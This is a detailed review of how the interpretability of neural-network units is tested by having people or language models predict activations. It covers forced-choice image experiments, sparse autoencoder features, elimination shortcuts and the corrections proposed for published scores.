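# Human prediction of neural network activations as a test of interpretability, and its automated substitutes

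## What it means to predict an activation, and why this became a test

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Programmers don't decide what the numbers in the middle stand for, so a network can work well while nobody knows what most of its parts do. Interpretability researchers try to describe those parts in terms people can understand.

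Such a description can be wrong and still sound convincing, so researchers need a way to test whether a part of a network is interpretable. In one common test, people look at some inputs that strongly activate the part, then predict which new inputs will activate it. If they do clearly better than guessing, the part counts as interpretable. Researchers developed the test on image networks. For text networks, a language model now usually makes the predictions instead of a person.

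### Units and activations

A unit is any single part of a network that produces one number, its activation, for a given input. The most familiar unit is the neuron, the smallest element of a layer. InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one of its neurons, which has a high activation for dog heads seen from any angle. Anyone who has looked at a few of the photographs that activate this neuron can predict that a new picture of a spaniel will activate it and that a picture of a bridge will not.

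Units in language models work the same way, except that the input is text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the unit. That share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the unit is barely active. The description "Arabic script" therefore explains the unit's strong activations very well but its weak ones poorly.

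Bricken and colleagues measured the overall match by correlating the unit's activation with a separate score for how likely the text was to be Arabic script. The correlation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 when they show no such tendency, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The result was below 1 partly because the unit is sometimes inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different unit is active instead. Researchers also use correlation to compare two sets of scores, such as those that people and an automated method give the same units.

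### Neurons with several meanings

Unlike the dog-head detector, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these have something subtle in common by generating images that maximize the neuron's activation. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared pattern. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests that browsers send to web servers, and Korean text. An earlier study of a small language model, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites, counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

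A neuron with several meanings is hard for a person to predict, because someone who has seen it respond mainly to cat faces will mispredict its activation on a car. Such neurons also make it harder to trace how a network computes something. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

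The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. This can work tolerably well if only a few patterns occur in any one input. Bricken and colleagues give a further reason that applies even without superposition. In their example, a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the network can give the correct token a probability of 1 there, but must divide the probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts. The average loss, which training reduces, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the network always divides the probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training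 therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few ingredients from a large set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the input is the list of 512 neuron activations in one layer, written **x**. From these the SAE computes 4,096 new numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, and sets any negative ones to zero. It then rebuilds the original list as

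**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant and each **d** is a direction, that is, a fixed recipe for mixing the 512 neurons. Training penalises the SAE for inaccurate rebuilding and also for the total size of the f's, so that for any given input nearly all of them are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and its f is the feature's activation, which people can try to predict just as they would a neuron's. The Arabic-script unit is such a feature. The neuron that most resembles it responds to a jumble of non-English languages, and nobody inspecting neurons one by one would have found it.

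SAE features are generally easier to interpret than neurons. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and that SAEs from separate training runs can yield different individual features. A feature's score therefore applies to only one way of dividing up that activity.

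### The word-intrusion test

The idea of testing interpretability by what people can work out predates this research. It comes from work on topic models, statistical methods that sort the vocabulary of a large document collection into themes. Researchers used to assert that the themes were meaningful and print a few good ones as evidence. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that claim in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another, so that it would not stand out merely by being rare. They then shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Most people readily pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, but they can only guess when the five topic words have nothing in common.

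A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. The score means little without the chance level, which is the average score that pure guessing would produce. With six words, the chance level is one in six, or about 17%. A score of 60% is impressive in that task but weak in a choice between two options, where the chance level is 50%. The number of answers also matters, because someone who guesses ten times between two options gets seven or more right about 17% of the time.

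One topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles contained the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven out of eight people named "taxis" as the intruder, although the topic model had put it there. In a comparison of three kinds of topic model, the kind that generally did best at predicting unseen text produced the topics on which people did worst. Predicting text well was evidently no guide to whether a model's topics made sense to people. Chang and colleagues closed by suggesting a "computational proxy that simulates human judgments", and later researchers set out to build one for neural networks.

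### Why the standard is a person's performance

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the general argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They called a system interpretable to the extent that its workings make sense to a person when explained. By this definition, interpretability depends on the person as well as the network, so measurements of the network alone cannot show whether it is interpretable.

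Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely each approaches real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests actual users on their actual task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as how few variables a model uses. They place word intrusion in the human-grounded class, as a case of what they call forward simulation, in which a person must work out the model's output. Predicting activations also belongs in this class, so a good score on such a test is not evidence that the explanation would help a doctor. They consider proxies most appropriate once human experiments have validated them, a demanding condition for any automated score. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable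 computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) gives a reason to take that condition seriously. It compared three methods of highlighting the important pixels in photographs of faces. The metrics computed without people did not rank the methods consistently or reflect how useful the highlighting was to the 62 participants.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, think we cannot define what makes a unit interpretable and then check for it directly. Philosophers have long failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for ordinary categories. Without an exact definition of a chair, nobody can state exactly when a unit detects chairs and nothing else. Klindt and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as an empirical matter, and their standard is how often people pick the image that activates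 a unit.

Their argument establishes that human judgement is needed at some point, but does not by itself show that people should predict something. Asking them whether they understand would be quicker, but the answers are unreliable. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students predict the outputs of classifiers with and without explanations, and found no sign that the students' ratings of an explanation's quality predicted how much it helped them. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's yes-or-no answers. Reading the model's own explanation raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

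Both of those experiments concern the outputs of whole models, but the same gap appears with single features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features from six image models and state how confident they were. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, but its features ranked last when people had to click where a feature was active in a new image. Independent descriptions of its features also agreed least. Six models are too few to show how confidence and performance relate in general, but they show that confidence can be high where performance is poor. Predictions can be checked against the feature's actual activations, however confident the person is.

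Prediction has its own weakness as a test, because the result depends on who is predicting and how long they have to think. InceptionV1 contains units that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smoothness on the other. These units confused even Olah and colleagues at first, but turned out to be simple, and they probably help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A lay participant given one minute might well have failed to predict their activations. Low accuracy can therefore mean that a unit follows no pattern people can understand, or only that the participant did not find the pattern.

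### Activations, effects and outputs

People can be asked to predict different things about a network, and success at one does not carry over to the others. This report is mainly about predicting activations, meaning how active a unit will be on a given input. The most literal version of this task is laborious. In a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw five images that strongly activated an SAE feature, then rated 16 patches in each of ten further images as low, medium or high, a total of 160 judgements for one feature. Most human studies use an easier task, such as choosing which of two images activates the unit more.

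Another possible target is the effect of changing a unit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can silence or stimulate any neuron in an artificial network and observe what happens to the output. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) separate input-based evaluation, which tests what activates a unit, from output-based evaluation, which tests what the unit does. The distinction matters because an SAE learns from activations alone, so its features could in principle reflect regularities in the data that the network never uses. To rule this out for the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues set its activation to zero and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Neuroscience has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that many regions of the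 human visual system carry information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it.

Finally, a person may try to predict the output of the whole model. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can do this. People who know the right answer can often guess the model's answer without understanding the model, so Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. This may not be enough when a language model replaces the person. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used the same balance, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, their language models scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, which means they reproduced many of its mistakes just by attempting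 the task themselves. This shortcut isn't available when predicting activations, because a unit's activation has no true answer apart from what the network computes.

### The unit and its explanation

People need some information about a unit to predict its activations, and a low score may be due to poor information. This problem is most acute for language models, where the standard procedure is to have one model write a sentence about what activates a unit and another predict activations from that sentence. If the predictions are bad, the unit may be incoherent, but the sentence may also be too vague, or the predicting model too weak to apply it.

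Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, dropped the written explanation and returned to the design of the word-intrusion test. They showed five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked which one did not. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, against a chance level of 20%, but the participants were the researchers themselves, who knew the material far better than recruited participants would. Paulo and Belrose also reject the assumption that an interpretable unit must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They consider it enough that a person can tell activating examples from the rest. Image tests have mostly worked this way from the start, since participants see reference images and no caption. Somebody still has to choose those images, and a poor choice can make a coherent unit look incoherent.

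## Forced-choice experiments with images

To choose images for the standard test of image networks, researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and take images from both ends of the list. Since 2020, researchers have used this design to find out which explanations help people most and which networks are easiest to understand. The results depend heavily on how close the images are to the ends of the list.

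### One trial

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers. In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images on the left that activate the unit weakly and nine on the right that activate it strongly. Two query images appear between them, all of them photographs. One query image activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to work out which is which.

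The answer is obvious if the photographs on the right all show dogs, those on the left show bridges, plates and lawns, and the query images are a spaniel and a teapot. The task is harder if the photographs on the right show a zebra, a staircase and a striped shirt, because the participant must first notice the stripes. It is harder still if the photographs on the right seem to have nothing in common.

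Zimmermann and colleagues worded the question as "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?", so participants did not need to know what a unit is. Participants chose a query image and rated their confidence with a single click on 1, 2 or 3 next to that image, with higher numbers for greater confidence. A green frame then appeared if the answer was right, and a red one if it was wrong.

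In most of these experiments, a unit is a channel, which applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, which the researchers average to get a single number. An image can therefore have a high activation because of one very strong match or many moderate ones. Activations can also be negative, and the "weakly activating" photographs are the ones with the lowest values.

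Each participant completed at least five practice trials and then 40 real ones, each about a different unit. Five more trials had an obvious answer, so the researchers could exclude people who clicked without looking. A unit's human interpretability score is the share of correct answers about it, and guessing gives 50%.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Researchers first used the test to check feature visualization, a popular technique that produces an artificial image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. Without added constraints, it tends to produce images that look like noise, so its designers added rules that favour more natural structure.

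The technique was supposed to isolate what drives a unit. Photographs can't do this, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in pictures. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will probably show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with InceptionV1, the network that contains the dog-head detector. In their first experiment, ten people who already knew about image networks judged 45 channels in a darkened laboratory. They saw synthetic reference images, photographic ones, or none. The query images were always photographs.

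Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With photographs, participants also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more often very confident in them. Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so participants could not reliably choose the right answer from the query images alone.

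The second experiment covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them without any expertise. Participants were again more accurate with photographs (91%) than with synthetic images (72%). Experts and lay people did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result encouraged the researchers to recruit lay people online for later studies. Accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

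Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these images show that behavior more precisely. This is a fair defense of the comparison as a test of feature visualization. But the 92% is still hard to interpret, because a participant can match one photograph to nine similar ones without knowing which of their shared properties activates the unit.

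The researchers saw signs of this when they looked through the results channel by channel. The easy channels tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones had reference images that were varied or had several competing things in common. But the researchers were "also often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and could not explain how the participants had done it.

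They also chose the images to measure the best performance people could achieve. The strongly activating query images were meant to rank in the top 20 of 50,000 photographs, but because of a programming error they ranked between 91st and 110th. The researchers warned that accuracy might be lower with less extreme query images, and planned to test this.

### Covering part of an image

People who know which part of a picture activates a unit should be able to predict the effect of covering that part. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a forced-choice task. The task used two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where the activation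 stayed highest. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more.

Since both copies come from the same photograph, recognising the general subject does not help. If the photograph shows a dog, the participant has to know whether the channel responds to the dog's eye, its whole face or the grass.

The reference images came in five versions, each seen by 50 online participants. One version mixed photographs and synthetic images. Another used photographs in which everything was blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel, which should have made the task much easier. The first two authors also did the whole test themselves, to estimate the performance of well-informed and motivated people.

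| Reference images | Online participants | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |

Reference images of any kind raised the online participants' accuracy by only six or seven percentage points, and no kind was significantly better than another. Synthetic images showed no clear advantage, even though they are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation and this task should have revealed that benefit.

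Participants who saw no reference images, and so knew nothing about the channel, still chose correctly 60% of the time, because the network's channels tend to respond to the parts of a picture that people also find important. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried simple rules that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was 63% accurate, as was always choosing the copy whose square hides less variation in colour and brightness. A score of 67% is therefore well above the 50% expected from guessing, but only slightly above what these simple rules achieve.

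These results are hard to compare directly with the 92% for whole photographs, because the covering task is harder for reasons that have little to do with understanding. The square has a fixed size and may cover only part of the relevant area. If a channel responds to a texture that fills the picture, covering any one patch makes little difference. Accuracy did tend to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. Still, the experiment shows that people can be good at identifying which photograph activates a unit but much worse at identifying what in the photograph activates it.

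### Nine networks of different sizes

By 2023 image networks were far larger than InceptionV1, and there were reasons to expect them to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so each one might respond to fewer different things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on the same visual patterns as people do.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. One was trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network.

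The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to judge 767 units. About 30 people judged each unit. The researchers selected each unit by choosing a layer at random, then a unit at random within it. Otherwise, most of the units would have come from the later layers, which usually have more of them.

With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newer designs than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images for every network where the researchers tried both. Synthetic images were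 more helpful for the network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version of the same network, but they were still less helpful than photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not make units more interpretable. They sized their study to detect a difference of ten percentage points between networks, which they considered practically relevant, so their data are better evidence against a large benefit than a small one. They also assumed that the patterns a network represents correspond to its individual units, which later work has challenged.

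Scores varied much more between units within a single network than between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for simple properties that would predict which units people find easy, and found none. It made no clear difference whether a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image or the unit was active only rarely. Layer position mattered in just two networks, both trained on the 400 million captioned images. Their later layers scored higher than their early ones, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.39 between a layer's position and its score.

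Participants' confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the studies of explanations for whole models. With photographs, high-confidence answers were correct more often than low-confidence ones for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks. People seem to know when they have found a pattern in a set of photographs, but not when the images look unfamiliar.

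The researchers published the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), after ImageNet, the photograph collection they used. Each record contains a participant's choice, confidence rating and response time, and the dataset also includes the images. Of the 133,310 trials, 76,000 passed all the quality checks and make up the main part of the dataset. The researchers intended it for developing automated measures of interpretability, and later work used it to develop one, the machine interpretability score.

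### Query images from further down the list

A score of 80% may overstate how well people understand these units, because the query images in the main experiment were extreme cases. For each unit, the researchers took the 180 most strongly activating photographs as possible reference images and the next 20 as query images. ImageNet's training set contains about 1.28 million photographs, so the strongly activating query image came from the top 0.02%.

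The researchers then repeated the experiment with less extreme query images on two networks, ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, which have similar designs but different training data. In the medium version, the strongly activating query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, meaning that 99% of photographs activate the unit less. In the hard version it came from the 95th percentile, and in the very hard version from the 85th. The weakly activating query image became less extreme in the same way. The reference images came from the extremes in every version.

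Accuracy fell at every step, with a steep drop at the first. With synthetic reference images, that drop brought participants close to chance. At the 99th percentile, about 12,800 photographs in the collection activate the unit more strongly than the query image does, compared with at most 199 in the easy version.

Almost every unit became harder to predict as the query images became less extreme, but accuracy fell far more for some units than for others. The size of the drop had little to do with how easy the unit had been at first, so the units that looked most interpretable in the main experiment did not reliably stay that way. Some of this change in ranking must be due to chance, though chance can't explain the fall in average accuracy. With 30 answers per unit, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 80% will typically be off by about seven points, and a unit that ranked near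 the top partly through luck will tend to rank lower when people judge it again.

The researchers meant to use the same 80 units at every level of difficulty, but only 63 were the same. They repeated the analysis with those 63 and found the same rapid decline.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit did one thing at the very top of the list of photographs and something quite different further down. Participants learn about the unit from the photographs at the top, which would then give no clue to the query image, so failing the test would be weak evidence that they had misunderstood what they were shown. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that two distinct kinds of behaviour would appear as separate peaks, or modes, in a graph of how many photographs produce each level of activation. For instance, a unit with a special response to a small group of photographs would have a small bump at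 the high end. They drew the graph for 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the harder query images to reflect the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

This defence has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the difficulty experiment. The more serious problem is that the graph shows only how many photographs fall at each activation level, so two kinds of content that overlap in activation can blend into one smooth curve. The Arabic-script feature in a language model is an example, since the text that activates it changes from almost pure Arabic at the highest activations to mostly other text near the lowest.

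For some units, the reference images may not teach participants how to answer the harder test. ImageNet sorts its 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories, or about 1,280 per category. If a unit responds only to one category, such as a breed of dog, the photographs of that breed would all rank well above the 99th percentile of activations, so neither query image in the medium version would show the breed. A participant who had correctly identified the breed would still have to guess, because something else would cause the difference between the two activations.

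The drop in accuracy could mean that people misjudge what a unit responds to, or that they identify it correctly but it explains only the unit's strongest activations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a high score in the standard test shows that people know what a unit responds to at its peak, but not that they could predict its activation on the vast majority of photographs, which activate it less strongly.

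How serious this is depends on the use. Someone who wants a detector for a rare and dangerous kind of input may need to know only about the strongest activations. Someone who wants to work out how a network computes its output can ignore moderate activations only if they have little effect on later layers, which the forced-choice test doesn't measure.

### Neurons and dictionary directions

All of these experiments tested a network's own units. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so their scores may underestimate how understandable the network is when researchers divide up its activity differently. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used the forced-choice test to compare the two approaches.

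They started from the 80 units of ResNet-50 that the 2023 study had used, with small changes for technical reasons. For each one they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and looked for recurring combinations of neurons in the same layer. Their method was non-negative matrix factorization. It arranges the activations in a table **A**, with a row for each piece of data and a column for each neuron, and looks for two tables **U** and **W** such that

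**A** ≈ **UW**

with no negative numbers in either. Each row of **W** is a direction, and **U** records how much of each direction every row of **A** contains. The set of directions is called a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder also produces a dictionary, but a much larger one. For each neuron, the researchers selected the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs, and then tested people on either the neuron or the direction.

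The three experiments recruited 560 people, and the analysis covers the 393 who passed the checks. In the first experiment, participants were right 78.8% of the time about neurons and 83.5% of the time about dictionary directions. The result for neurons is close to the 83% the 2023 study found for the same network, so the test gives broadly similar results when different researchers run it.

The second experiment tried to remove a shortcut. If the weakly activating reference images all show monkeys and one of the query images does too, a participant can reject that query image without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common. To prevent this, the researchers searched the 400 most weakly activating photographs for ones in the same categories as the strongly activating ones. If they couldn't find enough, they tried again with broader categories. Accuracy was then 76.2% for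 neurons and 85.1% for directions.

The gap had grown from about five points to nine, which would make sense if people had been using the shortcut mainly for neurons. But the change was not statistically significant, and after looking at the trials, the researchers concluded that their precaution had only partly worked. In a third experiment, which added synthetic images to the photographs, the figures were 74.1% for neurons and 80.0% for directions. Directions scored higher in all three experiments, and by a wider margin in deeper layers.

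*Local vs distributed representations* interprets the scores more cautiously than the earlier studies do. It describes them as a measure of visual coherence, or how well a set of images seems to belong together, so a high score may mean only that the images look alike. It calls the test only "a loose proxy of interpretability", partly because people normally learn a complicated visual category through practice and correction over many examples, and a single trial with 18 reference images doesn't allow this.

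The comparison also casts doubt on the conclusion that all nine networks are about equally interpretable. Some networks may mix more patterns in each neuron than others, in which case a test of neurons partly measures the amount of mixing. Scores could then differ between networks whose patterns are equally understandable, or hide a real difference between networks. Colin and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, made this criticism of the earlier comparisons in 2026.

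### From choosing to pointing

That 2026 study abandoned the forced-choice test for comparing networks, partly because of the results of a control experiment. The strongly activating reference images in the control carried almost no information, so the researchers expected participants to score 50%. Participants instead scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, which means that scores from different networks start from different baselines.

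In the replacement task, participants click where a feature is active in a new photograph. They first see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with heatmaps that mark where it is active. There is no wrong option to eliminate. A click on a place with average activation for that photograph scores 50%, and the score approaches 100% at the most active place. The features come from sparse autoencoders, so the test also no longer relies on neurons.

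The study tested six vision transformers, networks that process a photograph as a set of small patches. Two were conventional networks trained to classify labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, trained on broad collections of images to serve many purposes. The larger conventional network scored 86%, while the four foundation models, which are of similar size, scored between 71% and 79.7%. Written descriptions of the features also matched the images less well for the foundation models, and different people's descriptions agreed less.

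The 2023 conclusion that better networks are not automatically easier to interpret therefore still held when both the task and the unit changed. Across the six networks, the pointing score did not correlate significantly with accuracy at classifying photographs, although with so few networks only a very strong correlation would have been detectable. The networks did differ clearly when people had to point, contrary to the more specific finding that they all score about the same. The larger of the two conventional networks even did better, scoring about six points above the smaller one's 80.3%.

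In 2023, whether a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image made no clear difference to its score. In 2026, however, networks with more concentrated features scored much higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Both findings can be true, because the first compares units within a network and the second compares averages across six networks. The tasks also differ. A compact target is easier to point at, but the concentrated features also received better written descriptions, which suggests that ease of pointing does not fully explain the effect.

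Pointing does not solve the problem of extreme activations. Participants still learn about a feature from the photographs that activate it most, and a click shows only where they expect the feature to be active in one photograph, not whether they know how strongly it will respond to that photograph compared with others. The patch-rating task in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* comes closer to testing this but takes far more work per feature.

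## Control experiments on what the forced-choice test measures

A participant in the forced-choice test can answer by elimination, rejecting the query image that resembles the weakly activating photographs. A correct answer reached this way counts as much as one based on recognising what activates the unit.

### Choosing by elimination

Elimination works because there are only two options and the wrong one, like the weakly activating reference images, comes from the bottom of the unit's activation ranking. If the photographs at the bottom share a subject, the wrong option will often share it too. Knowing that a unit does not respond to corn can be enough to choose between two photographs, though it would be almost useless for picking the most strongly activating ones out of a thousand random photographs.

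When Borowski and colleagues interviewed participants after their first experiment in 2020, a few described a shortcut, an "exclusion criterion". Once they had spotted the weakly activating query image, the choice was trivial. Borowski and colleagues considered this a useful clue, and it prompted a second experiment that varied whether participants saw weakly activating images. They suggested that later studies aiming for peak performance might include such images. That made sense in a study of the best performance people could achieve. The shortcut is a problem when researchers treat the score as a measure of how well people understand a unit, especially when they use it to rank networks.

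### Uninformative reference images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how well people could do by elimination alone. They took trials from two of the nine networks in the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the strongly activating photographs with uninformative ones from the middle of the unit's ranking (25,000th out of 50,000).

Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers from 46 people), compared with the expected 50%. The 95% confidence intervals, 58.1% to 62.0% and 51.3% to 55.9%, both exclude 50%, though the second does so only narrowly. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they were calculated as if all the answers were independent, when each participant gave 40 of them.

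The extra correct answers probably came from the weakly activating photographs. Participants are less likely to have guessed from the query images alone, because people who saw no reference images in the 2020 study scored close to 50%. However, that study used a different network, and Colin and colleagues report no such check for these two networks. They also don't explain why the baseline was higher for ResNet-50. Perhaps the weakly activating photographs for its units more often share a recognisable subject.

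### Correcting the published scores

In the 2023 comparison, participants were right 83% of the time about ResNet-50 and 80% of the time about ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline from its score, ViT-B/32 ranked higher, at 26.4 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Subtraction assumes that elimination adds a fixed number of points to whatever understanding contributes. But a participant who has recognised the pattern in the strongly activating photographs has no need to eliminate anything. Suppose instead that people recognise the pattern in a share *u* of trials and always answer those correctly, and that in the other trials they fall back on elimination, which is right with probability *b*. The overall score *s* is then

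*s* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, so *u* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

This calculation gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 (0.23 / 0.40) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (0.264 / 0.464), so by this measure the two networks are nearly tied.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; previously titled *Local vs distributed representations*) offers some evidence about which assumption is better. It matched the categories of the reference images, which made elimination harder, and accuracy for ResNet-50's neurons fell only from 78.8% to 76.2%. If elimination had been adding ten points, removing it should have lowered accuracy to about 69%. The formula above predicts about 73.5%. The actual fall was smaller than either prediction, which is closer to the idea that elimination is a fallback.

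The evidence is weak because the precaution only partly worked. Some of the matching photographs came from categories up to four levels broader, so participants could still eliminate images that matched only loosely.

The 2023 comparison was designed to detect differences of ten points, so a gap of three was already too small to rank the networks firmly. The control is more important for showing how large the errors could be. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, about twice the gap between the published scores, and nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks.

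The ranking of networks can also change with the choice of unit. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* repeated the category-matched test on an older network, VGG16. Participants did about equally well on the neurons of both networks (76.2% for ResNet-50 and 77.1% for VGG16), but they did better on ResNet-50's dictionary directions than on VGG16's (85.1% against 81.5%). Colin and colleagues attribute this to more mixing in ResNet-50. Its directions averaged 0.40, against 0.45 in VGG16, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron).

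### Whether elimination is a kind of understanding

Knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it, and for some units it may be a substantial part. Neuroscientists have found that many neurons in the visual cortex are active even at rest, and that some features suppress them just as others excite them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, therefore used a computer model of each neuron to search 1.2 million photographs for the images that should excite it most and those that should push its activity furthest below the resting level. Someone who knew only what excites such a neuron would mispredict its response to many pictures.

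This argument applies to artificial networks only where low activations affect later layers. Many image networks set negative activations to zero before passing them on. A unit in such a network might have an activation of −5 for corn and −1 for a plate, but later layers would receive zero in both cases. A participant who has learned that corn produces the lowest activation has learned a fact about the unit that doesn't affect the network's output.

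Zimmermann and colleagues defended the test differently in 2023. They acknowledged that there is no agreed gold standard and that another task might give other results, but argued that theirs "closely mirrors how mechanistic interpretability is applied in practice". This fairly describes the reference images, because researchers do study a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. It is less convincing for the choice between two images. Participants can use elimination because they are guaranteed that one image comes from the top of the unit's activation ranking and the other from the bottom. Researchers normally have no such guarantee when they apply their view of a unit to a new input.

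### Pointing to a feature

The pointing task, in which participants click where they expect a feature to be active, yields what Colin and colleagues call a localizability score.

The 2023 study sampled units at random, whereas here the researchers chose features that mattered to a classification. They trained an SAE on the last layer of each network, allowing only 38 features to be active in any one patch of an image. They then picked one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and, for each network, selected the three features that contributed most to classifying that photograph. The features from different networks are therefore comparable in the job they do. This gave 1,677 trials per network but only 545 to 1,305 different features, depending on the network, because a feature could be selected for several photographs. Based on a pilot, the researchers decided to cover many features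 rather than test a few repeatedly.

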